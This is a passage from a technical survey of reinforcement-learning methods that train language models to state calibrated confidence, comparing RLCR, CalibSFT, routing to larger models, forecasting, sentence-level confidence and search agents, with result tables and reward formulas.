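The starting model may be one reason, and their experiments with three models partly test this. The table shows results on HotpotQA. Average confidence before training is estimated as accuracy plus ECE, which assumes that the untrained models were overconfident at every confidence level.

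| Starting model | Accuracy before | Implied confidence before | Accuracy after RLCR | ECE after RLCR | AUROC after RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7% | 0.93 | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 16.4% | 0.95 | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% | 0.95 | 61.8% | 0.23 | 0.58 |

Qwen3-8B remained badly overconfident even on the task it was trained on. If its remaining error was all overconfidence, its average confidence fell only from 0.95 to about 0.85. The starting model therefore seems to matter, but a higher average starting confidence can't explain Qwen3-8B's result, because all three models began at about the same level.

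Two explanations remain plausible. Qwen3-8B may vary its stated confidence less from one response to the next, leaving fewer low values to reinforce. Damani and colleagues don't publish the starting distributions, so this is hard to check. Alternatively, Qwen3-8B may have had less to gain from lowering its confidence. It was already right 61% of the time, so stating 0.95 made its Brier score only about 0.12 worse than stating its average accuracy would have. The difference was about 0.28 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.62 for OLMo-2. The gradient depends on this difference in reward as well as on the probability of stating the value.

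Damani and colleagues' training setup should also make it easier for a model to learn confidence values it rarely states. They sampled 32 responses per question, while Wang and colleagues sampled eight. A value that the model states 1% of the time appears in 28% of groups of 32 but only 8% of groups of eight. One pass over 20,000 questions gave Damani and colleagues' model 640,000 responses to learn from, about eight times as many as the 82,000 in Wang and colleagues' updates. Many of Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA questions also lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them, so low confidence earned a higher reward more often.

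Qwen3-8B's confidence transferred despite trouble on the training task. Its run ended with an AUROC of 0.58 on HotpotQA but reached 0.71 on unfamiliar tests, the highest of the three models.

### Supervised training before the reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues propose to widen the starting distribution with a stage of supervised fine-tuning, which they call CalibSFT. Unlike the warm-up that Damani and colleagues tried, it teaches the model specific confidence values. It works as follows:

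1. The original model answers each of 36,915 mathematics questions 50 times, and a program checks the answers.
2. Each response gets a target confidence, $c^* = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z$, where $q$ is the share of right answers to that question and $z$ is 1 if this response is right and 0 if it is wrong. The target replaces the number that the model wrote.
3. The developer draws the same number of responses for each target value. In the main experiment this gave 349 responses for each of 100 values.
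4. The model learns to imitate these responses. It learns the reasoning and answer only from right responses, but learns the confidence from all of them.
5. Reinforcement learning then proceeds with whichever calibration reward the developer has chosen.

If the model solves a question 30% of the time, a right response gets a target of 0.65 and a wrong one gets 0.15. The average target is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.30, the same as the success rate. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds for any weighting of the success rate and the response's correctness, so under a proper scoring rule the best single confidence for each question is still the model's true success rate on it. Equal weights also ensure that no wrong response gets a higher target than a right one, even when the wrong one belongs to a much easier question.

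The targets are less accurate for individual responses. If the model solves a question half the time, but one response has a 90% chance of being right and shows clear signs of it, that response's target averages only about 0.70. A model that learned the targets perfectly would underrate its best attempts and overrate its worst ones. The later reinforcement learning can correct this because RLCR scores each response against its own outcome.

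Before the third step, balancing, 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1 because the model either always or never solved the question. Balancing stops these targets from dominating, but it changes the mix of responses, so the proof no longer applies. On mathematics, after fine-tuning alone, the balanced version had a slightly lower AUROC than an unbalanced one (0.80 against 0.82), a similar Brier score (0.17 for both), and a much higher effective number of confidence values (30 against 3).

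The fourth step keeps the model from copying bad reasoning while still showing it examples of low confidence. When Wang and colleagues taught confidence only from correct responses, ECE on mathematics was 0.17 instead of 0.14. When they taught confidence without reasoning, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 43.6%.

Most of the compute CalibSFT uses goes to sampling responses. Fine-tuning took 8.8 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for RLCR, but sampling 50 responses to every question took another 147. A version with ten responses per question needs about 32 GPU-hours. Developers can also reuse the samples for several methods, which spreads the compute across them.

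### Five methods under one set-up

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same mathematics collection with five calibration methods, each with and without CalibSFT. Rewarding Doubt started from a model that had already completed RLVR, and the other four learned to answer and to state confidence at the same time. These are the averages over the eight mathematical sets:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with CalibSFT | AUROC | AUROC with CalibSFT | ECE | ECE with CalibSFT |
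|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3% | 67.2% | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 67.6% | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| CoCA | 63.6% | 65.1% | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 64.8% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| C3RL | 65.6% | 66.2% | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The second table covers eight sets from outside mathematics, most of them factual questions:

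| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with CalibSFT | AUROC | AUROC with CalibSFT | ECE | ECE with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 44.0% | 45.7% | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 43.7% | 45.6% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| CoCA | 43.7% | 45.6% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| DCPO | 44.0% | 44.8% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| C3RL | 43.4% | 44.6% | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

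For comparison, the original model had an ECE of 0.34 on mathematics and 0.47 on the general sets, and RLVR had 0.32 and 0.52.

Without CalibSFT, no method is best at everything. DCPO has the lowest ECE on mathematics but one of the highest outside it. Rewarding Doubt and CoCA are less well calibrated than RLCR on mathematics but better on the general sets. Wang and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour any of the five methods, so their comparison is more neutral than those by the methods' inventors. Most of their results come from single runs, but when they repeated RLCR and DCPO with three random seeds, AUROC varied by well under 0.01.

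C3RL did far worse here than in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, where it usually had a lower ECE than RLCR. If a model is already certain of every answer, C3RL's threshold reward does little to make it state other confidence values. On mathematics, 83% of the C3RL model's responses stated the same confidence value.

Damani and colleagues' masked version started from an RLVR model and ranked its answers poorly. Rewarding Doubt used the same order of training and raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.73 to 0.81, so starting from an RLVR model doesn't always prevent a model from learning to rank its answers.

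The comparison is also an exception to the finding that RLCR reduces accuracy somewhat. RLCR averaged about one point higher on mathematics than RLVR, which averaged 64.2%. On AIME24, RLCR scored 59.5% and RLVR 52.9%, whereas Ma and colleagues found that RLCR lost almost ten points on that set. AIME24 is too small for either result alone to show much about hard questions.

### How much CalibSFT helps outside mathematics

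CalibSFT improved average AUROC and ECE for all five methods, on both mathematics and the general sets. The AUROC gains were larger on mathematics (0.04 to 0.11) than on the general sets (0.01 to 0.05). Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered AUROC on the general sets from 0.66 in the original model to 0.61. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised it above 0.70 for every method except C3RL, so fine-tuning can't replace reinforcement learning.

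Although ECE fell on the general sets, stated confidence still matched accuracy poorly. RLCR with CalibSFT had an ECE of 0.18, which a model with the same accuracy would also get by stating 0.5 on every answer. The Brier scores are more encouraging. Stating 0.5 every time would give a Brier score of 0.25, and without CalibSFT all five methods did worse than that, though Rewarding Doubt only narrowly. With CalibSFT, all five did better, scoring between 0.22 and 0.24.

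Part of the improvement comes from a general drop in confidence. On DROP, a reading test on which the models are right about 80% of the time, CalibSFT raised DCPO's ECE from 0.02 to 0.14, although its AUROC improved from 0.59 to 0.76. On NQOpen, a set of short factual questions, RLCR's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 52 points before CalibSFT, and its ECE was still 0.31 afterward. But the models also matched their confidence to difficulty better. Across test sets, the correlation between RLCR's average confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96 on mathematics and from 0.51 to 0.73 elsewhere, though each correlation is based on only eight sets.

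Wang and colleagues lowered RLCR's ECE on the general sets from 0.33 to 0.24, without any extra training stage, by having the model state "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a probability. They counted "high" as 0.75, so the model could no longer give a confidence near 1 on questions that it mostly got wrong. But the coarser scale also lowered AUROC, from 0.69 to 0.64.

The accuracy gains from CalibSFT on the general sets come mostly from LiveBenchReasoning, a set of reasoning puzzles. This test accounts for about three-quarters of the average gain with RLCR and all of the gain with Rewarding Doubt, DCPO and C3RL. The original model answered 52.9% of the puzzles correctly. RLVR reduced this to 29.3% and RLCR to 31.8%, but RLCR with CalibSFT reached 42.3%. CalibSFT seems to have prevented part of the loss caused by the mathematics training, without teaching the models to answer factual questions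 better.

The results don't establish that CalibSFT works by widening the variety of confidence values. On the general sets, Rewarding Doubt used the equivalent of only four values and RLCR seven, yet Rewarding Doubt had the lower ECE and a slightly higher AUROC. A model can rank its answers well with a few values if it gives the higher ones to answers that are more likely to be correct. CalibSFT also explicitly teaches the model which of its answers were wrong, and it adds training that the plain versions didn't get. Running reinforcement learning from the unbalanced version, which was about as well calibrated but used few values, would separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues compare the balanced and unbalanced versions only before reinforcement learning.

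## Tests of the stated confidence in use

Average scores such as ECE and AUROC don't measure whether people or software make better decisions by relying on a model's stated confidence. Some decisions need only a good ranking of answers, while others also need the right level of confidence.

### Choosing among several answers

A common way to improve a model's accuracy is majority voting, sampling several answers to a question and taking the most frequent one. Damani and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence in that answer. Suppose a model answers a question five times. Three responses give 1912, with confidences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two give 1921, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.6. Majority voting picks 1912, but the weighted vote picks 1921, by 1.3 to 0.7.

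With the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model, voting weighted by stated confidence had higher average accuracy across HotpotQA and the six unfamiliar tests than plain majority voting or taking the single most confident response. It also beat two methods that replace stated confidence with the probability the model assigns to its own text. The average doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the unfamiliar tests.

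This result could not have been predicted from AUROC, because AUROC compares answers to different questions. A model that only recognizes which questions are hard can get a high AUROC, but it would give every answer to a question the same confidence, which would reduce weighted voting to majority voting. The improvement suggests that the RLCR model can also tell its better attempts at a question from its worse ones. CoCA gives a model no incentive to learn this, because it uses the same target for every response to a question.

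Damani and colleagues also kept one answer fixed, sampled several analyses of it, and averaged the resulting confidences. This improved the Brier score only modestly. For $K$ confidences $q_i$ with average $\bar{q}$, and an outcome $z$,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - z)^2 = (\bar{q} - z)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - \bar{q})^2$$

The last term, the variance of the confidences, is exactly how much averaging improves the Brier score. If the confidences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the score improves by only 0.01. The RLCR model usually stated similar confidences for the same answer, so averaging could improve the score only slightly. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that all the analyses share.

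### Confidence in competing answers

The RLCR model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but to more than 1 on unfamiliar tests, which shows overconfidence. A total of 1 is much weaker evidence of good calibration, because a model that gives two wrong answers a confidence of 0.5 each also has a total of 1. The total also depends on how many different answers are sampled. The model writes each response without seeing the others, so it can't adjust one confidence to fit the rest.

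Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, avoid this last problem by training a model to list several different answers in one response, with a confidence for each. For $K$ answers, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - z_i)^2$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. With one answer, this is the RLCR reward. With three, each right answer still earns a full point, but its Brier penalty counts for only a third as much. An honest model then expects $p - p(1-p)/3$ from an answer with probability $p$ of being right. Near $p = 0$ this rises with a slope of 2/3, while the RLCR reward has a slope of 0, so the model has a stronger incentive to improve on hard questions.

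Qwen3-8B was trained on three tasks. DDXPlus consists of medical diagnosis questions, which may have several right answers. The modified HotpotQA questions lack one or both key paragraphs, and MBPP consists of short programming problems. The table compares the multi-answer model with an RLCR model that answered each question three times. The third column evidently counts repeated answers only once.

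| Task | Training | Right answers per set of three | Accuracy of top answer | Tokens | ECE of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | RLCR | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 | 0.02 |
| DDXPlus | Multi-answer | 0.77 | 43% | 510 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-answer | 0.27 | 19% | 622 | 0.31 |
| MBPP | RLCR | 0.89 | 27% | 518 | 0.53 |
| MBPP | Multi-answer | 1.38 | 48% | 251 | 0.37 |

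The multi-answer model found more correct answers on every task and used less than half as many tokens. Its top answer was less accurate on DDXPlus, perhaps because the reward treats all three answers alike, so it doesn't encourage the model to put the most likely one first.

On HotpotQA, the multi-answer model was much more overconfident about its top answer than the RLCR model. Puri and colleagues found that its three confidences tended to add up to 1, which made them consistent with one another but far too high, because the right answer was among the three for only 27% of the questions. Each model was tested on the task it was trained on, so these experiments don't measure transfer to new domains.

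### Deciding when to call a larger model

A small model is cheaper to run than a large one but makes more mistakes. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes COREA, a system that uses stated confidence to divide questions between the two. A 7B model answers every question first and states its confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, the system discards the answer and passes the question to a 32B model.

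COREA trains its small model with GRPO on 16,000 mathematics problems. The reward combines correctness and format with a penalty of $|c - \hat{p}|$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $\hat{p}$ is the share of right answers among eight responses to the question. On mathematics tests from outside the training collection, COREA cost 21.5% less than using the 32B model for everything, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. On two tests outside mathematics, it cost 16.8% less, with the same loss of accuracy. These cost estimates assume that prices rise in proportion to model size and that output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens.

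These figures don't show how much the stated confidence contributed, because sending random questions to the large model would also save money. If a system sends a random share $s$ of the questions to the large model, its expected accuracy is the small model's accuracy plus $s$ times the difference between the two models' accuracies. The table compares this expected accuracy with COREA's results. Random selection would cost slightly less than COREA, because the questions that COREA sends to the large model tend to need longer answers.

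| Test | 7B alone | 32B alone | Share passed on | Accuracy if passed on at random (calculated) | COREA accuracy | Cost saved | AUROC of 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath (held-out training task) | 56.6% | 69.0% | 59.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 6.7% | 0.77 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 81.2% | 43.1% | 76.2% | 80.0% | 16.4% | 0.81 |
| GSM8K | 90.3% | 95.6% | 17.1% | 91.2% | 94.2% | 55.7% | 0.78 |
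| OlympiadBench | 36.5% | 47.0% | 65.6% | 43.4% | 44.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.9% | 81.7% | 63.8% | 79.6% | 81.3% | 12.3% | 0.63 |
| GPQA | 34.2% | 43.4% | 45.8% | 38.4% | 38.2% | 21.7% | 0.54 |

The stated confidence adds three to four points of accuracy on three of the mathematics tests, 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, and nothing on GPQA. COREA saved 21.7% on GPQA, but choosing at random would have done as well, which is consistent with the near-chance AUROC there.

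On OlympiadBench, by contrast, the system gains only about one point over random selection, even though the small model ranks its answers well. This is probably because many of the problems it sends to the 32B model are too hard for that model as well. Routing improves accuracy only on questions that the small model gets wrong and the large model gets right, and the small model's confidence doesn't directly indicate whether the large model will answer correctly.

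Savings are also limited because each question that COREA passes to the large model is answered by both models. On the held-out DeepMath problems, an answer from the small model cost about a quarter as much as one from the large model, so a system that passed on more than about three-quarters of the questions would have saved nothing.

The level of confidence therefore matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues trained another 7B model with the ordinary Brier penalty on each response. Its average AUROC over the six tests was the same as the main model's (0.72), but at the same threshold it passed 88.1% of the CommonsenseQA questions to the 32B model. The system matched the 32B model's accuracy but cost 10.1% more than using that model alone. A lower threshold would probably have recovered some savings. The 7B model trained by RLVR had the opposite problem, being so confident that it passed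 on only 1% of the DeepMath problems, and the system was no more accurate than the small model alone.

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for each test to the 32B model's accuracy on that test. A developer with a new kind of question wouldn't know this accuracy without labelled examples, so the results somewhat overstate how well the stated confidence transfers.

A calibration reward may not be necessary for routing. Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on the RLVR model's activations. By the same calculation, the probe beat random selection by 1.1 points on GPQA and 1.4 on CommonsenseQA, about as well overall as the stated confidence did outside mathematics. On the DeepMath problems, COREA had a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than the probe only when the required accuracy was 62% to 67%.

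### Smaller and larger models

Most experiments with calibration rewards use models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the same reward. They trained the 32B model only on mathematics, but its ECE fell on all six tests, including CommonsenseQA and GPQA. RLVR without the confidence reward worsened the 32B model's calibration on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and CommonsenseQA. The benefit therefore extends beyond small models, although this evidence comes from only one larger model.

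The 1.5B model was harder to train. Its stated confidence fell during training until it was 0 in most cases. A penalty on absolute error should have this effect when a model rarely solves the questions. Zhang and colleagues used a version from step 30 of 150, before its confidence had fallen far. With that version, the system cost 33.1% less than the 32B model on the DeepMath problems but was 13.2 points less accurate, partly because the small model was overconfident about problems beyond its ability.

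### Forecasting real events

Forecasting suits calibration rewards because every question eventually gets an answer that the developer didn't have to write. The model states the probability of an event, and the developer computes the reward once the outcome is known.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14B model in this way. Its ECE was 0.042, significantly lower than that of o1, a much more expensive reasoning model from OpenAI. They also used the forecasts in a simple trading rule. A contract that pays \$1 if an event happens is worth buying only if the event's probability exceeds the contract's price, so a trader needs the right level of confidence as well as a good ranking. The rule earned a hypothetical profit of \$127 with the trained model's forecasts and \$92 with o1's. The evidence for the difference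 in profit (p = 0.037) is weaker than the evidence for the difference in calibration (p < 0.001).

When using the model, Turtel and colleagues sample several predictions for each question and take the median. Like averaging confidences, this reduces noise but does not correct an error that all the predictions share.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to forecast events using only information from before each event, and rewarded its forecasts with proper scoring rules. The model's Brier score improved on benchmarks of real-world forecasts. This result and the routing experiments, which also used a 32B model, are evidence that calibration rewards work in models several times larger than those in most of the research.

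Both studies tested forecasting models on forecasts, so the results are only weak evidence of whether the models' stated confidence would carry over to mathematics or trivia. But forecasting could supply the varied training questions that other calibration experiments lack. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training environment that generates about 2,000 questions a day about upcoming events in many domains. The environment stores the model's predictions and updates the model after the events occur.

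### Long texts with a confidence for each sentence

A single confidence is not very informative for a text in which some sentences are true and others false. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC* (a different team from the one behind COREA), trained models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with reference material and gives it a factuality score $f$ between 0 and 1. With the confidence $c$ rescaled to the same range, the reward for a text of $n$ sentences is

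$$r = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \frac{f_i \ln c_i + (1-f_i)\ln(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ are scaling constants. This is a log score that allows for partly true sentences, and the best confidence for a sentence is its factuality score.

The reward doesn't penalize false sentences if the model assigns them low confidence. A model could therefore earn a high reward by writing obvious falsehoods with low confidence or trivial truths with high confidence. Zhang and colleagues added rewards for informativeness and format, and report that the texts stayed as long and as accurate as before.

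Two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained on WildHallu, a set of descriptions of people, places and other things that users had asked chatbots about. One version only imitated examples of correct confidence, and the other also had reinforcement learning with GRPO. Bios, which covers people, and PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies, were used only for testing. In the table, both versions rate the same fixed texts, and GPT-4o judges the facts. The rank correlation measures how well the order of the confidences matches the order of the factuality scores.

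| Test | ECE, untrained | ECE, imitation | ECE, GRPO | Rank correlation, untrained | Rank correlation, imitation | Rank correlation, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallu | 0.060 | 0.152 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Bios | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.042 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| PopQA | 0.237 | 0.259 | 0.062 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Most of the improvement in ranking answers by confidence came from imitation, which also made the model's ECE worse. Reinforcement learning then corrected the overall level of confidence. Both improvements carried over to the new sets, which is better transfer than most RLCR models achieve, but the change of task was also smaller because all three sets ask for a factual description of something. On TriviaQA, which has a different format, Zhang and colleagues report that their models came close to Rewarding Doubt, which had been trained on TriviaQA.

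The trained model's main practical advantage is speed. It states its confidence as it writes, while LUQ, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, samples several texts and checks whether they agree. The trained model processed the WildHallu test set about 20 times faster than LUQ. Combining the two methods raised the rank correlation by about five points on average, so they detect partly different errors.

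### Agents that use tools

An agent that searches the web or runs code has a further source of error, because it may trust a tool's output too much. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They compared its average confidence on questions that it got wrong with and without tools:

| Test | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
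|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME24 | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the tools, since search results are noisy while a program gives definite feedback. However, the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the kind of question may explain part of the difference. Even with code, the model's average confidence in wrong answers was close to 0.9.

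They then trained search agents with two calibration rewards. The first is RLCR with the Brier penalty reduced to a third. The second gives $1 + \beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right)$ for a right answer and $-\beta_2 q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. At confidence 0, RLCR gives 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. The second reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a deliberately wrong answer can never earn as much as a right one.

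The second reward is less different from the first than it appears. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both equal 1/2, it is exactly 1.5 times the first reward, and the two have the same optimum. If the two constants differ, honest confidence is no longer best. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence is

$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2(1-p)}$$

With $\beta_2$ twice as large as $\beta_1$, a model with a 50% chance of being right should state about 0.33.

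Xuan and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a local copy of Wikipedia to search. ECE fell by up to 68% compared with the baselines, and AUROC rose by up to 17%. In a transfer test on 1,000 checked questions from SimpleQA, ECE also fell substantially. The agents stayed better calibrated when they searched the live web instead of the local copy, a change that deployed agents would also face. In both tests, though, the basic task was still to look up short factual answers.
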